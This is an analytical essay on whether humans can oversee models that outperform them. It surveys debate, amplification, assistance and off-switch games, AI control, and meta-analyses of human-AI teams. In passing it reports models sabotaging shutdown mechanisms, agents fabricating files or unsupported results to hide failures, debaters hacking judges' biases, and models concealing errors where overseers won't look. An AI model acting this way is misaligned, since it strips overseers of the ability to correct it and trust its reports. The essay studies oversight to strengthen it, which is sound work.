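# What human-AI teaming failures imply for human oversight of superhuman models

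## Human oversight of models that outperform the overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of AI systems by people with the authority to change what a system does or to stop it. In its most familiar form, the human in the loop, a person must judge, approve or be able to overrule the system's output before it takes effect or before developers use it in training. The overseer is the person who evaluates the output, together with any tools they use to do so.

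Human oversight makes obvious sense when the overseer knows the work better than the system does, as when a senior pharmacist checks a trainee's prescriptions, but less obvious sense when the system is better at the work. A model is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best available overseer on that task, so the same model can be superhuman at finding bugs in code and mediocre at deciding what is worth building.

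*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the human in the loop to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents an automatic system from doing harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises a grave act, and in machine learning, the person supplies labels and corrections from which the system learns. Someone who uses an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and browsing the web) may now do all three jobs at once, usually while trying to do their own work.

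In a looser arrangement, the human on the loop watches a running system or reads its records afterwards and steps in if something looks wrong. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) did this when they reviewed transcripts of students' conversations with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. One tutor can cover many more conversations this way, but the students have already read any bad answers the tutor finds.

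### Where people sit today

Human oversight begins during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Raters' mistakes therefore affect the model's later answers. If raters tend to prefer a confident falsehood to an awkward truth, the model learns to produce confident falsehoods. Developers have handed much of the rating to other models, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, points out that people still help to train those AI raters, test them and write the rules they apply. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and that this human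 judgement is fast becoming the weak point.

Oversight also happens before release, when the developer's staff and sometimes outsiders test a finished model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The best-known outsider is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Its evaluators see what developers choose to show them because, as the same paper notes, the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

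Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they can say no when a request invites some thought. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the user's approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

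That move fits a wider shift away from having people approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for people to approve each action in a long chain, and recommends that they decide at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is. Often a machine does the first sorting. In the kind of monitoring that the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes, a detector flags worrying behaviour and triggers either an automatic safeguard or a human review, so the reviewer sees only what was flagged.

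ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German-language post, summarises a November 2026 letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister that gives figures from the developers themselves. Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on its internal platform. At OpenAI, the average researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day. No researcher could properly read that much work in a day, even if they were cleverer than every agent.

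### People with decision aids

Psychologists and engineers were studying people who work alongside fallible machines long before language models existed. Much of this research began with automated cockpits and control rooms. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the system fails. Later researchers studied medicine, courts and offices, where the machine gives advice and a person decides.

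Four terms from this work come up constantly.

Over-reliance is following advice when it is wrong. A writer lets the spell-checker "correct" a surname that was right to begin with.

Under-reliance is ignoring advice when it is right. For example, a cook whose smoke alarm has often gone off over toast ignores it when a pan is on fire.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's answer over contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a clear "road closed" sign. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. A person can also follow wrong advice because they are tired or have no evidence of their own to check it against, and these causes need different remedies.

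Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which they gave an 80% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. To know which of a model's answers to distrust, an overseer needs confidence scores that differ between the good answers and the bad ones.

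Jain and colleagues asked paid raters to judge whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. They measured under-reliance as the share of items on which the fact-checker was right but the rater was wrong. To measure over-reliance, they took the items the fact-checker got wrong and tested whether raters with its help did worse than raters without it. They needed this comparison because raters would have misjudged some of those sentences anyway, so attributing every error to the fact-checker would overstate its influence. They measured the fact-checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

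The results of this tradition are often discouraging. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. In another, people who made decisions with a computed risk score anchored on it, adjusting too little from that starting point. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that human-AI combinations on average do worse than the better of the two alone.

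The European Union's AI Act lists what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this includes interpreting the system's outputs, overriding them and staying alert to automation bias. They object that such rules seldom address whether a person can do all this at each decision. The objection is fair, because telling overseers to stay alert does little against a bias that works mostly by dulling alertness.

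### Weaker judges, stronger systems

AI safety researchers approached human oversight differently, through what they call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the term. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues treated it as the problem of training a system well with only a little human attention, which is scarce. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were defining it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more raters helps with the first problem, but it helps much less with the second if none of the raters can follow the work.

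Scalable oversight in this later sense means methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger models, usually with AI help. Some researchers prefer the name amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also suggest just reviewing a large number of outputs. The proposals range from AI critics that point out flaws to debates between models before a human judge. In each case, researchers hope to make judging the work easier than doing it. For example, a reader who could not have found a proof may still be able to check it if someone breaks it into small enough steps.

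Little is known about how well this works outside the laboratory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical, and the *Comprehension Audits* paper reports no documented case of a leading developer using such a protocol in production. The two research traditions have also interacted surprisingly little. Jain and colleagues argue that they should work together, because how an AI can draw better reasoning out of a human rater is fundamentally a question of human-computer interaction, and researchers in that field have been running the relevant experiments for decades.

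### How far ahead the models are

Models' lead over people is large on work with checkable answers and absent on some work that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR in November, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people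 did.

Spotting a dangerous command seems to be checkable work. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The human figure may therefore be too low for a careful engineer, but it would have to be far too low to close the gap.

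### Known answers and honest mistakes

People do badly with AI advice in decision-aid experiments, but nearly all of those experiments rest on two conditions that oversight of a superhuman model may not meet. The results therefore may not show that people will do badly as overseers of such models.

Experiments on human-AI teaming need an answer key, because the experimenter must know the right answer to say that a rater was wrong to follow the machine. Shi and colleagues, who wanted tasks that resemble real safety work, looked through more than forty candidate collections. They required that at least 90% of the reference answers be correct and that a screening model score below 70%. They rejected many candidates because models already did almost perfectly on them. The 3,957 remaining items have settled answers that models still get wrong, and such items become rarer as models improve.

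In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the answer key came from high-quality human raters. That is sensible while the best raters are better than the model. Once they aren't, a model that notices something the raters missed is marked wrong, and a human who replaces the model's correct answer with the raters' mistake is marked as a good overseer. Software tests and proof checkers don't have this problem, but there is less need for human judgment where a program can settle the answer. Much of what agents now produce, such as long reports or research plans, has no single correct answer to check against.

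The other condition is that the adviser errs by accident, as when a model misreads a skin lesion. A more capable model's errors could instead be concentrated where its overseer is likely to miss them, even without intent. Training on human approval favours whatever raters approve, including errors they fail to notice, so the errors that remain are disproportionately the ones people miss. A model might also deceive on purpose, and if it can predict what its overseer won't inspect, it can hide problems there. Jain and colleagues raise the possibility that future models will sabotage the rating process, and Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results.

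Some experiments touch on deception. For example, 570 of the items in Shi and colleagues' collection concern deceptive conduct by a model. But the raters' own assistants in that study were ordinary models with no instruction to mislead, so the study mostly did not test the harder case, in which the overseer's own adviser is deceptive.

There are decent reasons to expect the failures seen in human-AI teams to carry over to the oversight of superhuman models. Anchoring and fatigue come from the person, so a better adviser doesn't remove them. It may make them worse, because an overseer who has seen five hundred good answers in a row has little reason to look hard at the next. However, most of the experiments put people, many of them crowd workers without special training, in the rather poor position of accepting or rejecting a finished answer. An expert with a week, good tools and a model's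 work laid out in checkable steps is in a different position, and scalable oversight is largely an attempt to create those conditions. Better arrangements could fix the failures if they come from the overseer's position, but will help only for a while if they come from the gap in ability.

To count as contributing, a human overseer has to do more than be present or occasionally say no. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of those. That could be called a contribution, but one could also ask how many harmless commands the same people would have blocked, how much time they spent, and whether a second automated check would have caught more than six.

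## Say what the human is there to contribute

Whether a person adds anything to a decision depends on what they were supposed to add. A patient considering surgery knows better than anyone how much they would mind losing the use of a hand, but couldn't check the surgeon's stitching. Alignment proposals also give people very different jobs, and each job makes sense only if a particular claim about people is true. If people are bad at spotting a model's mistakes, that is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on them to spot mistakes, but not obviously for one that only needs them to know what they want.

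Most of these proposals are forms of cooperative alignment, in which safety comes from people and AI each contributing what the other lacks. Constraint-based alignment instead relies on limits on what the AI may do, whether or not it cooperates.

### The judge

The human's most common job is judging. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on training from human feedback, the overseer compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. This works because judging is often easier than doing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Anyone can see whether the robot landed on its feet, even though hardly anyone could specify the movements.

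So the method needs people to recognise good work. For work too hard to judge unaided, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner. Suppose one model gives a count of the prime numbers below a billion. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can point to the half of the range where the count is wrong, then the half of that half, and so on. After about thirty halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many long games. Given one model's answer and no opponent, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a quickly checkable proof.

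Most questions don't divide as neatly as a range of numbers, so debate rests on a broader claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated whether this is true for human judges as an empirical question. They worried about a judge who already believes the lie, and about one who can follow any three statements of a debate but not a hundred. They could accept debates that end in an honest "we can't tell", but thought successful lies could be disastrous.

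Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since tried to specify exactly how good the judge must be. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would need to make to show that a debate-trained research agent is safe. Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, so the argument needs only a limit on systematic error. A judge who is wrong at random a fifth of the time might still train an honest debater, but one who is wrong only one time in twenty, always in favour of answers that flatter them, will train the debater to flatter. An accuracy score therefore isn't enough to tell whether someone can do this job.

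Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their argument to secure. They exclude questions of value and suggest letting debaters block certain kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. During training, a model that imitates human judges would do the judging, so the argument also requires that the imitation be accurate.

This can go wrong in two main ways. The debaters may learn to play on the judge's prior beliefs, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking. Because of such biases, *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether true arguments will be more persuasive to a human judge. Or a dishonest debater may make an argument so tangled that even its opponent can't find the flaw. The opponent can then only guess where the false step is, as *An Approach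 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, so even a flawless judge would never be shown it.

### The divider of tasks

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, in which the person's job is closer to a manager's. The person breaks a question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the team's answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new model. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, people train models to help them evaluate work, then use those helpers to train models for work that is harder to evaluate. Someone judging a company's accounts, for instance, might have one helper match invoices to payments and another look for unusual transfers.

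Both proposals require that hard tasks can be divided into pieces a person can handle, and that people can work out how to divide them. They also require that small errors don't add up to large ones. If a conclusion depends on a hundred pieces, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all hundred are right only about 37% of the time.

Some work may be impossible to split into parts that people can check separately. Buhl and colleagues raise this problem for debate, which also breaks an argument into parts, and it seems just as serious here. An experienced researcher's sense that a project won't work may come from having seen many projects fail, and a list of small, checkable steps may not reproduce it. They also describe an argument that uses the same term in different senses in different places, so that each part looks fine to whoever checks it even though the whole is false.

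### The thinking partner

In his 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people working with computers to set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while the machines did the routine work that prepares for a decision. He thought machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, so the partnership could be temporary, though possibly long and very productive.

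The most popular example later came from chess, where Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player used a computer. People called each human-computer pair a centaur. For some years a good centaur could beat a computer playing alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. The 2023 essay "Cyborgism", by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, applied a similar idea to alignment research. The researcher closely steers a language model's text, choosing among its continuations, and remains responsible for the goals and long-term planning. Under more recent proposals for "co-alignment", people and the model both adapt so that each learns about the other.

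All of these need complementarity, meaning that people and models err on different items, so that a good combination could beat both. Even an intelligent person who is right on 90% of questions adds nothing to a model that is right on those questions and a few more.

### The author of rules

In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people contribute at the beginning by writing principles. During training, a model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to choose between answers. This AI feedback replaces much of the case-by-case rating by people. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes the principles as a substitute for continuous human judgement.

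Having people write principles for a model to apply spares them the tiring part of oversight. A small group can spend months debating and revising a document, whereas a rater may have a few minutes for each answer. But the group must be able to say what it wants well enough for a model to apply it in cases the group never thought of. A badly worded principle also does more harm than a rater's mistake, because it affects every case the model applies it to.

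### The holder of the goal

Another tradition starts from the assumption that people can't correctly write down what they want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall a vacuum robot whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. They propose instead what most researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the human's goal, which only the human knows, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does.

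*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the idea as three principles. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The human can therefore be worse than the robot at every practical task and still supply information about those preferences that the robot lacks.

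The human also has a reason to teach the machine what they value. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Without the robot, the person would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this would probably infer that they strongly prefer paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they hardly prefer one to the other and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

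This only works if the robot understands that the person may be teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. One shape needs the next block at the side, while the other could take it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot assumes that the person is simply building, and gives the side-only shape a probability of b. Seeing a block go at the side then raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), so 25% becomes at most 40%. If the person wants the side-only shape, the robot will therefore finish the wrong one whatever they do. A robot that expects the person to choose informative moves can get it right.

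Until recently, researchers could solve such games only when they were tiny. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer, and scales the method to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. Even at that scale, the theory requires the person to have a goal and to act in ways that reveal it. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people sometimes can't rank two options. If a rating form forces them to choose anyway, they may choose differently next week, which will look irrational to the robot.

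### The off switch, with numbers

That matters because, in this theory, the robot's willingness to accept correction depends on how well the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether the action is good for them.

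Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

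0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, only if e is below 0.4, so the robot should defer even to a rather poor judge. But if the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot should defer only if e is below 0.05.

| Chance the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if e is below |
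|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

In each row, the person must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead. The person fails this condition by definition when the model is superhuman at telling whether its own actions are good for the user. Human error weakens any kind of oversight, but here it also removes the robot's reason to accept oversight.

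The case for deferring is stronger when a mistake does more harm than a success does good. If the 0.95 stays the same but the bad outcome is worth −100, acting is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, so deferring is better as long as the person is wrong less than about a third of the time. It also matters which errors people make. Deferring to someone who approves everything is worth exactly as much as acting, because they never block a good action or stop a bad one. The robot then has no reason to disable its switch, but the switch provides no protection.

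Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more realistically, with people who err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot benefits from deferring when it is unsure and the person is discerning, but not when it is confident and the person often overrules it for no good reason. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

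Making the robot permanently unsure of itself is a possible fix, but it would make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more, and that the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. According to a follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), they concluded that a useful robot needs a fine balance between its own uncertainty and the person's rationality.

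A robot that knows things a person doesn't may stop deferring to them, even if the person makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

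Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these two cases, giving the person more information sometimes makes the assistant defer less. An overseer of a superhuman model will often lack information, so the case for deference depends on the overseer knowing something the model doesn't. In assistance games this is usually the goal, and a model that learns the goal well enough no longer needs the overseer to supply it.

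### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game happens once, but an overseer may face hundreds of decisions a day. Overman and Bayati extend the game to a long series of decisions. At each step, an AI agent either plays (acts on its own) or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts or oversees. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to ask.

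The paper's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting on its own instead of asking, the human doesn't lose by it. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then nearly trivial, since whatever is good for one is good for the other. The hard part is mostly writing a safety penalty that covers what is actually unsafe. The guarantee weakens quickly if the two rewards differ. If each can differ from the shared reward by κ per step, and a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, the bound on the human's loss is 400κ.

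Still, the game shows that an overseer can help without being good at the agent's task. In one simulation, an agent had learned a route that later turned out to cross lava. The simulated overseer didn't know where the agent was going, and replaced dangerous moves with random ones that avoided the lava. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching the lava, with interventions about 28% of the time. In a more realistic test, agents used tools such as payment services to follow vague instructions. They learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and only 3.9% of the safe ones. An agent that asks this selectively would suit overseers with little attention to spare.

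But the overseer in the realistic test was another language model, and the set-up guaranteed a safe result whenever the agent asked and the overseer stepped in, so e in the off-switch sum was zero. The Oversight Game thus replaces the claim that people know the best action with the weaker claim that they recognise danger when an agent points to it. That is easier to believe, but even though Anthropic's testers had a permission prompt, they stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

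### Limits and vetoes

Supporters of constraint-based alignment prefer not to depend on a model's reasons for deferring. The best-known work of this kind is AI control, which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues developed to keep models safe even if they deliberately try to get around the safeguards. People have to decide in advance what the model may access or change, and keep the ability to stop it.

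Setting limits is attractive because it seems to require much less of people than approving each action. A bank that caps a clerk's transfers at £1,000 doesn't need to understand every transfer, and a clever argument for sending £50,000 doesn't change the cap. The people who set the limits can also take their time, unlike someone approving commands all afternoon.

A veto can work in the same way. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of progress on the task could outweigh it. The robot would then obey the instruction regardless of how often the person giving it is wrong.

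This obedience leads to worse results when the robot is right. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and a blocked one 0, and the person errs 20% of the time. If the robot correctly believes its action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 on average and deferring only 7.5, so a binding veto loses 1.5 per decision. But if the robot is overconfident and the true probability is 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring 4. The robot in the off-switch game would bypass the person in both cases, because it acts on its own estimate of 0.95. I think this is the best argument for constraints, since they still protect people when the model misjudges its own reliability.

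But someone must still know when to use the veto. Google DeepMind once argued that its models were safe partly because staff would oversee them at least as well as they oversee human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that DeepMind asserted this without demonstrating it. Ordinary oversight didn't prevent the trading disasters at Knight Capital and Société Générale, and reviewers are unlikely to keep up as AI output grows. People might also fail to understand the work of a model with superhuman coding ability, even if it hid nothing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* adds that control techniques don't give developers a way to determine when automated research has become too risky to continue.

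Setting a limit also doesn't ensure that a model will obey it. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models of 2025 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other input.

In practice the two approaches mix. The debate-trained agent that Buhl and colleagues describe would work in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, send back something like a research paper, and lose everything else when its developers reset the machines. Those limits make the judges' job easier, because an occasional bad judgement can do little damage before the next round of training.

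## Compare the team with the person alone and the model alone

To find out whether a person adds anything, researchers usually compare how the person, the model, and the two together score on the same task. Suppose an inspector finds 60% of the faults in a batch of circuit boards, a model finds 80%, and the inspector finds 75% with the model's help. The inspector has gained 15 points from the model, which is called augmentation. But the factory would have found more faults by using the model alone. The team would achieve synergy only if it beat both the inspector and the model, which here means finding more than 80% of the faults.

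### What 106 experiments found

The main evidence is the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched more than 5,000 papers and kept only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from diagnosing diseases to summarising social media posts. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

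They used a measure called Hedges' g to compare tasks with different scoring systems. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (roughly, how much they typically vary), with a correction for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

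On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On the exam, the team would score about 6 points higher than the person alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two.

On average, the teams scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval of −0.03 to 0.62 includes zero. People nevertheless often retell the result as teams losing to the AI, and MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, reports that teams did not surpass AI systems working on their own. The −0.23 is lower than 0.30 because it compares the team with the better of the person and the AI, and the person was better in 121 of the 370 results. That comparison is slightly harsh on teams because it picks the winner after the scores are in, when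 some of the winner's lead may be luck, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand.

### When teams win and lose

The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a 2023 study by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who gave people different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

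| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. On their own, they did little better than a coin toss, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule it. With the birds, people scored well on their own and improved on that score by accepting the AI's answer on some images and rejecting it on others. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whose answer to trust. If they are right, people overseeing a superhuman model may have trouble judging when to overrule it.

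The kind of task also mattered. On decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, teams scored −0.27 against the better of the person alone and the model alone, while on creative tasks they scored +0.19. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and their average wasn't clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work leaves more room to share the job. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture and the AI can fill in the details. Most oversight is more like the decision tasks, since an overseer typically approves or rejects something, though writing a constitution for a model is closer to creative work.

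Some popular remedies made little difference. Teams scored −0.25 when the AI explained its answers and −0.21 when it didn't. Showing the AI's confidence had no significant effect either, nor did using experts instead of other participants.

Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In one, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on its analysis of a patient before it made an assessment, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, AI-written summaries that people edited were worse than summaries people wrote from scratch. Synergy averaged +0.22, but three experiments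 are far too few to establish a general advantage.

### Radiologists with a better adviser

The hotel-review participants were amateurs at a task that people do badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested professionals on work close to their daily job. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Along with the X-ray, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Medical records rarely settle what such patients had, so the study used the averaged judgements of five experienced chest radiologists as the answer key.

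The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists could still add information from the clinical histories, which the AI had not been given. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the AI's estimates and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average gap between its estimates and theirs shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the answer key.

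Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both came partly from the same X-ray. The first mistake alone would only waste some good advice, but the second can make a decision worse than it would have been without advice.

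Suppose one in ten patients has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The AI's estimate is also higher because of the same shadow, so it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, and puts the probability at 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons, so a system that can discuss an X-ray might do better. Still, these radiologists had professional training and relevant information that the AI lacked, which is more than many overseers will have.

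Radiologists' use of AI also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone can't show whether they learned to trust a good tool or stopped checking it.

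### Trials with language models

Most of these results come from systems that sort images or predict numbers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, this time using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (−0.35).

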